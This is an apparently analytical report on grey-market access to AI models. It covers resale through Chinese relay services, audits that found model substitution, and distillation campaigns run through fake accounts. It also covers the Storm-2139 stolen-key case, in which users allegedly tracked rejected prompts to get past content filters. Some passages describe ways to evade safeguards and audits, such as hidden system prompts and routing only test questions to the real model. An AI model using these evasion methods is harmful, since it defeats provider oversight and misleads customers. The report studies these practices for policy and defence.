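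This argument explains why Chinese customers need an intermediary, but not why they pay only 14 cents on the dollar. Customers in Russia, or in countries where Claude is sold, can also save money by using a transfer station. Opening the Chinese market would therefore shrink the trade without ending it. It would also defeat the purpose of the block, which is to keep Anthropic's best models away from companies that the Chinese state can pressure.

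Anthropic also earns money from the customers it is trying to remove. Buyers of grey-market access to Claude brought in up to $2.3 billion for Anthropic, according to the headline of *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) in the Russian business daily Ведомости (Vedomosti). This widely repeated figure is more than Anthropic itself disclosed.

In the papers it filed for its stock market listing, Anthropic estimated that customers it had identified as breaking its rules generated 5% to 7% of its $33.242 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Lenta.ru's *Оценен заработок ИИ-компании на заблокированных подписчиках* (2026) reports that Vedomosti used those percentages to calculate a range of $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion.

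The arithmetic behind the $2.3 billion figure is right, but the figure covers more than transfer stations. The estimate includes customers who broke any usage policy or commercial term, so it counts spammers and fraudsters as well as people who bought access through resellers. The resellers' customers are also in Russia, Iran and elsewhere, not only in China. However, the estimate leaves out customers Anthropic had not caught. The real income from transfer stations could be much less than $2.3 billion, and nobody outside the company can work out how much less. For comparison, Lenta.ru reports an estimate of 100 to 150 million roubles a month, less than $2 million, for Russian customers who reach foreign models through Chinese proxies.

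Anthropic has a reason to act slowly because it counts payments from such customers as revenue until it cuts them off. When the company first filed, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported its warning to investors that stricter enforcement could reduce growth. But these customers may not be profitable. Those who share a subscription may use far more computing power than it pays for, and Anthropic already has to buy expensive short-term capacity when demand exceeds its supply. Stolen cards bring in no lasting revenue. Anthropic therefore has both financial and security reasons to close such accounts.

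### Which intermediaries a duty could reach

Requiring transfer stations to identify their customers would achieve little, because their business is hiding those customers and most stations already ignore the Chinese rules. But the stations depend on lawful companies. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, with Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao, 2026) argues that Washington already has the tools to go after the resellers.

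The hosting companies are the easiest to reach. Team Cymru's cluster of 304 relays ran on servers in the United States, so the companies hosting them are subject to American law. A host could find out who was paying for a server and respond when a developer reported it. It would have to be careful, since a lawful company may be running the same software, but it could ask the customer about the server's use.

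Relays run on 457 networks, so an operator expelled by one host could move to another, possibly outside the United States. Like the identity check, a duty on hosts would make it slower and more expensive to replace what Anthropic shuts down. By the break-even calculation, a relay that must replace its server as well as its accounts needs each account to last longer to make a profit.

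## What buyers of resold access receive: an audit of 17 services

A customer who buys access through a transfer station sees a model name, a price and an answer, but the operator decides which model produces the answer. An operator can save money by using a cheaper model than the one the customer chose, which researchers call model substitution.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic comparison of such services with the developers' own APIs. The researchers, from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, identified 17 services that offer indirect access to models, including in regions where the developers do not sell. They tested three of them in depth between September and December 2025.

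### How the researchers found the services

The CISPA team looked for unofficial services by checking where the code published with research papers sends its requests. It started with papers from two 2024 AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of the 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 called at least one unofficial service. The team then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that called the same addresses. Those projects revealed more services, and the team repeated the search until it found no new ones.

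The 17 services appeared in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most authors worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access. The method finds services that academics use and may miss those that companies or programmers prefer. Finding a service's address in a paper's code does not prove that the published results came through that service.

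Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had shut down by the time of the paper's latest version, so nobody could repeat experiments that relied on them.

### Test scores through three services

The team tested eight models on each of three popular services, which it labelled A, E and H. Three of the models were from OpenAI, three were from Google's Gemini family and two were from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but none were Claude models. The team put the same questions to the official APIs and ran every test three times.

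The widest gap was in medicine. Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions from a medical licensing benchmark through Google's API, but about 37.00% through each of the three services. On a legal benchmark, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the services.

This result is weak evidence of model substitution, because a fingerprint test identified the model correctly on all three services. The researchers suspect that the sellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. However, the three services, run by different people, matched the official answers almost equally often, between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time. A shared supplier could explain the similarity, as could a default setting that differs between Google's interface and the format resellers use. The researchers did not establish the cause.

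Gemini-2.5-flash also accounts for most of the average loss in medicine and law. Average accuracy across the three models tested fell by 16.96 points at service A, 15.71 at E and 14.75 at H. Without Gemini-2.5-flash, the average losses are about 3.2, 1.3 and 0.3 points, based on the team's counts.

In competition mathematics, Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points lower through Service A than through the official API, and DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 38.89 points lower. Service E's scores in mathematics and science were on average within 2.64 points of the official ones.

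### Which models were answering

To identify the models, the team used LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with a database of answers from known models. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one the service claimed to sell.

| Model on sale | Closest match | Service | What the match would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
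| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A and E | A much smaller open model |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H | A small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H | A small open model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H | The same family without reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3 of March 2025 | A | An older version |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A and E | A newer, more expensive model |
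| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A | A more expensive model |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H | A more expensive model |

Four of the 11 matches were to a more expensive model than the one on sale, which a seller trying to save money would have little reason to use. The two GPT-5 matches are also doubtful. Those services scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 in competition mathematics, and a small open model could hardly have come that close. Qwen2.5-7B solved 3.33% of the same problems in the team's test. A fingerprinting error is a more likely explanation.

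The evidence of substitution is strongest for GPT-4o-mini at H and DeepSeek-Reasoner at A, where the fingerprint indicated a weaker model and the mathematics scores also fell sharply. Some sellers almost certainly substituted models, but 45.83% is probably an overestimate of how often this happened.

### How to test a service from outside

Buyers can't reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that a model's answer gives only its family name and developer. A reseller can usually change even that answer with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the customer's message.

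A better test uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. Asked to pick a number, each model favours some numbers over others. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turned these habits into a test:

1. Ask the official API to pick from a short list, such as letters or colours, 1,000 times, and count the answers.
2. Ask the suspect service the same question 50 times, with the same settings.
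3. Calculate how often each answer should appear if both run the same model.
4. Measure the gap between the expected and actual counts, and work out how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.
5. Repeat with four other questions and combine the results, giving most weight to the questions that show the clearest difference.

Suppose that the choice is between A, B and C, with these invented counts:

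| Answer | Official API, 1,000 answers | Suspect service, 50 answers | Expected from the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 15 | 29.3 |
| B | 300 | 20 | 15.2 |
| C | 100 | 15 | 5.5 |

The expected numbers come from pooling both sets. Of all 1,050 answers, 615 are A, or 58.6%, so 50 answers should include about 29.3 As. The size of the gap is the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = sum of (actual − expected)² ÷ expected

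The service's three answers contribute 25.0 and the official API's contribute 1.3, for a total of 26.3. If both ran the same model, chance would produce a total above 6.0 only one time in 20, and a total of at least 26.3 about twice in a million. If the service had instead answered A 28 times, B 17 times and C five times, the total would be 0.4, which would give no reason to suspect a different model.

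Miao and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 models and could reliably tell them apart with 250 requests, which cost less than five cents. CISPA used an older test, based on the same principle, that compares whole passages of text. It found a significant difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

Factual questions can also fingerprint a model. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for questions about obscure facts, at the edge of a model's knowledge, that the model always answers the same way but other models often answer differently. A consistent wrong answer works as well as a right one. They measured how often the official model disagreed with its own earlier answers, then tested whether the suspect service disagreed with those answers significantly more often. The method caught all 155 substitutions in their main experiment and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution.

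### What can fool the tests

These tests detect differences in behaviour, which can have innocent causes. A lawful aggregator or an application may add its own system prompt or change the settings that control how varied the answers are. When Miao and colleagues made such changes to genuine models, even minor changes often triggered an alarm for GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models, while Claude passed at least 69% of the time.

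A developer may also update a model without changing its name, so a test needs fresh official answers for comparison. Even the software and hardware that run a model leave recognisable traces in its answers, according to *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026).

CISPA tested its two methods on six endpoints whose real models it knew, and measured false alarm rates of 3% and just under 5%. Fang and colleagues found much higher rates when they varied the system prompts and settings, with LLMmap wrongly flagging 19 of 30 honest set-ups and the text comparison wrongly flagging 29. Fang's group was promoting a rival method, but its result is a reason to doubt a CISPA flag that no other evidence supports.

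Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run and changes its answers only slightly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of quantised models from that of the originals, and the classifiers did no better than chance. A seller could therefore deliver a degraded copy that many tests would miss.

Dishonest sellers can also mix models, or recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, simulated a seller that replaced some answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their test caught the seller in 4% of trials when it replaced a quarter of the answers, and in 77.7% when it replaced half.

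Test questions that look like ordinary requests are harder to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses such questions, but the tester must run a genuine copy of the model, so the test can't be used for models such as Claude, whose weights are secret.

### Audits of Claude and newer models

Fang and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and service across six resale platforms and flagged seven. Six of those were among the 11 sold as Claude. On one platform, answers from the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official model's answers 47.9% of the time, while the official model's own answers differed from each other 4.3% of the time.

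Seven platforms sold Claude at both a lower and a higher price. The cheaper version of Opus failed the test on five of them, and the more expensive version failed on one.

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 services selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They flagged seven of the ten cheap services and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. CISPA had found no link between price and accuracy, so paying more is at best weak protection. Eleven to 18 days later, seven of the 35 service-model pairs they retested had gained or lost a flag, so a single test soon goes out of date.

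The same study also found evidence of inflated bills. For the same question, OpenAI's API counted 36 input tokens, while three services each counted about 4,400. One of the three let customers see their balance, and it had charged for the extra tokens. The services may have added a long hidden system prompt to every question or reported a false number. Four services also returned requests to use a software tool even though the researchers had forbidden tool use, but this did not recur in the second round.

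### What happens to the developer's safeguards

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and publish the results. Those results describe the model as the developer runs it, but a reseller's customer may be using a different model with different refusals, or the right model with hidden instructions. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 answered six of 40 questions correctly when told to refuse if it did not know the answer, and 20 after they removed that instruction. An operator could change a model's behaviour just as much by adding one sentence.

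CISPA measured the effect on safety by sending harmful requests disguised to get past refusals. An automated judge scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 officially, so its answers were almost always safe either way. The largest gap was in the opposite direction, with Gemini-2.5-flash scoring 0.90 officially and about 0.67 through the resellers under one attack. The lower score does not mean that the resellers had better safeguards, because a model that reasons less may be worse at decoding a disguised request.

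Substituting a small open model for Claude may reduce the danger from a malicious customer, because the small model is less capable. But Anthropic cannot see or refuse a request that never reaches it. Ordinary customers lose more, because a clinic or software company that chose a model for its published test results could be relying on answers from a model that nobody tested for that purpose.

Safety research has the same problem. A researcher who had tested Gemini-2.5-flash through one of these services would have overstated its resistance to the attack. Nobody knows how many of the 187 papers contain wrong results. CISPA has notified authors without accusing them of misconduct, since few people knew of the risk when most of the papers were written. It estimates that rerunning 30% of the papers, a share chosen only for illustration, would cost $115,000 to $140,000.

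### Signed responses and lists of sellers

A developer could digitally sign every response by attaching a code that only the developer can produce but anyone can check. If the signature covered the model's name, the full request and the answer, customers could detect a swapped model, an edited answer or a hidden system prompt.

Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' output, including reasoning. But *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that only the company that signed the output can verify these signatures. Customers would need a public way to check them.

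Lawful intermediaries also make changes that would break a simple signature, such as converting a request from one company's format to another's. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed receipts that record how a response changed on its way to the customer. Wu and colleagues point out that even a signed token count does not prove that the seller counted correctly.

Developers may also not want to provide signatures, because a customer in Shanghai could use them to find out which transfer stations deliver the real Claude, and this would make the unauthorised trade more dependable. Anthropic has a much better reason to offer signatures to customers of authorised intermediaries.

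Other proposals would prove which model ran without relying on a developer's signature. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to do this for secret models using a mathematical proof that an ordinary computer can check. Earlier proofs were far too slow. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that they took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of the Llama 2 generation.

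A public list of authorised sellers would be much simpler. A company's purchasing department or a journal editor could look up a seller in a minute. They could confirm that the seller has an agreement with the developer, but not which model it is running. In a blocked country, customers would learn only that no authorised seller exists.

Unofficial assurances are a poor way for buyers to check which model they are getting. CISPA found that several resellers had begun displaying "model verification passed" badges on their price pages. Some websites now test and rank resellers, but Wu and colleagues found that the sites' public descriptions omit the error rates needed to interpret their scores.

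CISPA wants conference reviewers to treat an undisclosed third-party service as a threat to reproducibility, much like a dataset of unknown origin. It also suggests that researchers in blocked regions work with co-authors elsewhere who can query the official API.

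## Distillation campaigns run through proxy networks

Transfer stations serve AI companies as well as programmers. Anthropic says several Chinese companies have used resold access to Claude for distillation. Distillation does more lasting damage than ordinary resale, because a company that has trained on Claude's answers keeps the benefit after Anthropic closes the accounts.

### Why distillation takes many accounts

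Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate. A small model learned to reproduce the probabilities that a larger model gave to each possible answer. Outsiders cannot copy Claude this way, because developers do not reveal enough through their APIs, according to Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

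Today "distillation" usually means a simpler process in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer may also use the strong model to clean up training data or to grade the answers of the model being trained.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and CNAS notes that OpenAI sells customers tools for distilling its models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as a common step in training the year's leading models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, a US company, began one stage of training its Inkling model with data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That was lawful because Moonshot publishes Kimi for others to use, whereas Anthropic and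 OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts the usual training set for copying a skill this way at around a million prompts. A single account has a usage limit, and Anthropic would soon notice one that asked a million questions about the same skill. According to *DistillGuard* (2026), a provider cannot distinguish an individual distillation request from a legitimate one, so it has to look for a pattern across requests, which is much harder to detect when they are spread over thousands of accounts.

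### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main skills sought | Evidence particular to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
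| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, computer use, vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Timing matched the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, the best-known of the companies, accounted for less than 1%. Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a programmer using a coding assistant could easily produce.

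Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence" after comparing internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests and the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Keen programmers also switch quickly to new models, so the switch is useful evidence mainly when combined with the rest.

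Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them, but other companies' accounts offer some support. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from its models and had used third-party routers to get around its restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Microsoft researchers reportedly saw people linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

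Transfer stations are meant to hide the customer, but Anthropic still received enough identifying data to name individuals. It probably caught the less careful operators, so its figures don't reliably show which companies distil most.

One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, though Anthropic did not say whether these were among the 24,000. The network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so an account's history could look like the work of several ordinary people, and closing the account would also cut off those customers. Anthropic must have separated the three companies' requests from everyone else's to reach its count of 16 million, but it did not explain how.

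### The accusation against Alibaba

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter dated 10 June 2026 to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, and its AI lab, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

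That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 a day for each account. If Anthropic was closing accounts throughout, fewer were active at any one time and each would have handled more exchanges, but still few enough to pass for normal use. The number of accounts was only about 0.2% of the 11.4 million that Anthropic banned in the first half of the year.

Alibaba had no comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. At the time, Alibaba was suing the Pentagon for including it on a list of Chinese military companies, which Anthropic had cited in its letter. In the letter, Anthropic also asked for penalties on companies that distil without permission, continued chip controls, and clearer antitrust guidance so that American developers could share more information about these campaigns. Anthropic had a commercial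 interest in all three requests and was preparing to list its shares. Those interests are a reason to want its evidence published, though a company that had something valuable stolen would make much the same requests.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies made the accusation official. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. They list four routes:

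- the developers' own APIs
- cloud platforms that host the models
- API aggregators
- transfer stations

The companies allegedly spread their requests across several routes so that no single seller would see the whole campaign. Three of the four routes run through lawful businesses, many of them American. A US rule could reach these businesses more easily than it could reach a relay operator in China.

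The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this claim is hedged and that the agencies did not allege that Beijing directed the campaigns.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with model release dates. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed. DeepSeek later updated both models, which could explain some entries, but the list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period. The error may be only in the dates, but it is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's company-by-company lists.

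### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

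Part of Anthropic's argument follows from the fact that monitoring and account bans operate outside the model. They never appear in its answers, so nobody can copy them by training on those answers. Refusals do appear in answers, so a new model might learn them, but experiments would be needed to find out whether it does.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, started with three small models that already refused most harmful requests. They trained each to imitate a larger model from the same family on harmless instructions, once in a chat format, which marks who is speaking, and once in plain text. They also trained the small models on the same data without a larger model to imitate. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, on the test where chat-format distillation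 did the most damage to each model.

| Small model | Before training | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | Chat format, no larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2 billion parameters) | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama (3 billion) | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen (3 billion) | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation in the chat format weakened all three models. But ordinary training on the same data did just as much harm to Gemma and Qwen, so imitating another model was probably not the cause for those two. Only Llama became clearly worse because of distillation. The experiments also used the larger models' output probabilities, which a company distilling Claude could not obtain.

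A second experiment resembles the alleged campaigns more closely because it used only a commercial model's answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts designed to defeat safeguards, in ten languages. To try to make three open models safer, they trained them on o1-mini's replies, which were mostly refusals. Instead, Gemma's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama's rose by 1.4 points, which could have been chance.

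About a third of o1-mini's replies were borderline cases, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject. When the team removed them, distillation did less damage to the models' safety, and two models ended up safer than they had started. Distillation can therefore pass on refusals, but doing so takes care, and a company that wants Claude's coding skills has no particular reason to try.

Both experiments used models far smaller than those of the accused companies, and neither tested training on millions of coding exchanges. Governments have tested some of the companies' actual models. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted offensive cyber operations despite its safeguards when US and UK government evaluators tested it. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models that the agency had tested (NIST (2026)). The September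 advisory accuses both companies of distillation, so the difference between their models probably has more to do with how each company trained its model afterwards.

NIST adds that anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Publishing a capable model therefore matters more for misuse than whether its maker distilled Claude. Distillation increases the risk mainly if it makes the published model more capable.

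### China's replies

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. It called distillation a neutral and common technique, accused the United States of double standards and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry added that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The Thinking Machines case supports this, but the company did not need fake accounts, and the ministry's reported remarks did not address the use of such accounts.

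Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

### How much distillation explains

The three agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' AI development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show how much effort the companies made, but not how much they gained.

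CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep running distillation campaigns if they did not benefit from them. It also compares volumes. Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, while all the examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 by imitation contained about 6.4 billion.

Lambert thinks MiniMax collected enough data to improve its models meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect, and that distillation was not crucial for any of the companies. At his assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected between 1.5 billion and 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites about 4 billion as enough to distil R1 into another model. DeepSeek's data may therefore have mattered more than Lambert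 thinks, unless its exchanges were much shorter than average, as grading tasks might be.

Lambert's stronger objection concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. The model has to learn from its own attempts, which take most of the computing power to produce, so Claude's answers cannot replace them. As developers rely more on this stage, copied answers contribute less to the final model. CNAS replies that a distiller can use an American model to grade the attempts, and Anthropic did catch DeepSeek using Claude this way. Lambert answers that such grading is messy, that the best models are too expensive to use as graders, and that, judging by its numbers, DeepSeek was probably running a small experiment.

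Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, concludes from what it calls patchy evidence that distillation might cut the computing power a company needs several-fold. But Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, so Epoch doubts that distillation could close the gap.

The disagreement is sharpest over Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, because the two releases were too close together. Both could be partly right if Moonshot collected the data but gained little from it.

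Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, named OpenAI as its creator, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*. These responses suggest that the training data included text from American models, but they reveal little about how it got there or how much it helped. Jamestown cautions that not all such distillation is necessarily adversarial.

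Other critics expect that losing all access would have little lasting effect on Chinese companies. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that data from leading models gives a helpful head start in teaching a model to reason but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would be worst for independent companies without the data that companies like ByteDance or Xiaomi have.

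Both sides have something at stake. Anthropic supports chip controls. Critics cite China's rapid progress as proof that the controls have failed, but Anthropic argues that this progress depends partly on copied American work. Lambert helps build open models, and data generated by other companies' models is important for training them. Settling the question would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies that hold the necessary data keep it private. On present evidence, distillation probably saved some Chinese companies a good deal of time and computing power, but calling it the core of their work overstates its role.

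### Whether anyone can stop it

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, argues that US efforts will have limited effect because distillation is an offshoot of a grey market that ordinary customers keep profitable. He expects the sellers to adapt to anything short of an outright ban on access. He considers penalties against particular companies more promising, but doubts that the US would risk its trade relations with China to impose them.

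Lambert thinks fully restricting distillation is "almost impossible" as long as developers sell their best models through APIs. A developer could keep its strongest model for its own products or for selected customers, but it would give up revenue and inconvenience everyone else.

The agencies recommend three less drastic steps. Developers should improve their detection, share information with clouds and aggregators, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Pooled accounts make this more likely, because the developer cannot be sure whether a given request comes from MiniMax or a student.

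Information sharing does less harm to bystanders and directly addresses the splitting of requests. If a company sends a quarter of its traffic through each of the four routes, each seller sees a moderately busy set of customers, and only a combined record would show the same templates arriving through all four at once. Requiring clouds and aggregators to report such patterns could supply that record. The requirement would not cover relay operators or a company that bought logs from them.

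## Stolen and surplus API keys

A transfer station in China needs a steady supply of new accounts, but a reseller with a stolen API key can use the account of a customer who has already passed the provider's checks. The best-documented example is a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which allegedly sold stolen access to people who wanted to make sexual deepfakes.

### The Storm-2139 case

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate images that its rules prohibit. The keys were for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group responsible had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft does not know exactly how the group obtained all of them.

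Buyers of the alleged service ran a program that turned a typed description into a request to OpenAI's image generator. The program sent the request to a relay, which used a stolen key to pass it to Microsoft. Microsoft says the group generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The program also reported which descriptions Microsoft's filters had rejected, which helped the group learn how to get past the filters.

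Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court let the company seize a website important to the operation. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would help Microsoft identify the people involved and find out how they made money. The company also cut off the group's access.

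In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia in Iran, Alan Krysiak in the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the company had identified two more people, in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. Seven alleged users of the service remained in the lawsuit under placeholder names.

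All four named defendants apparently lived outside the United States, but their service depended on American companies. Its web addresses ended in .org and .net, which organisations in Virginia administer, and the relay allegedly saved its images on an Amazon server there. Microsoft used these links to argue that a Virginia court had jurisdiction. The lawful suppliers were easier to reach than the operators, as with the relays that Team Cymru found on American servers.

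After the seizure, some members blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, credits the lawsuit with cutting off the group's revenue. The list reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases but no arrest or judgment in this one, so the allegations against the four named defendants appear to be untested in court.

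The trade continued after the lawsuit. In February 2025, weeks after the case became public, the security company Sysdig reported finding more than 20 similar relays. Yuen's relay allegedly ran on Google keys, and Krysiak's and Tấn's relays also served models from several other companies. Cancelling Microsoft's keys would therefore have left much of the network running.

### Why a stolen key passes the checks

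Azure OpenAI was more selective than many services. Microsoft set eligibility criteria and required customers to give an accurate name, location and contact details. After that, a request needed only a valid key, a random 52-character string that did not identify the sender.

A stolen account hides misuse better than a fake one because it belongs to a real company with a working payment method and a history of ordinary use. Closing the account would punish the victim, so the provider has to cancel the key and let the customer create another. The thief can then switch to a key stolen from somebody else.

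A stolen key also gives the thief any privileges the customer has earned. Microsoft lets approved customers loosen its content filters, or turn off abuse monitoring so that it does not store their prompts. These exemptions are meant for companies with sensitive data and a low risk of misuse. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes tools that thieves used to test stolen Azure keys, including one that checked whether content filtering was on.

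Victims of LLMjacking, security researchers' name for the theft of access to language models, may not be AI customers. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports that by September 2024, attackers were trying to use stolen cloud credentials to switch on models that the account holder had not enabled. Sysdig also found that some thieves sold this access to people whom AI companies had banned, or to buyers in sanctioned countries.

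Microsoft discovered the Storm-2139 thefts because of the content of users' requests. Content checks would not expose a thief who asked for nothing forbidden. Three of the seven unnamed users, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, apparently broke no content rule, so the most likely sign of their use would have been the bill of the customer whose key they used.

### How keys leak and who resells them

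Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves use automated tools to search for them. Other thieves steal keys by breaking into a company's systems or infecting an employee's computer with malware.

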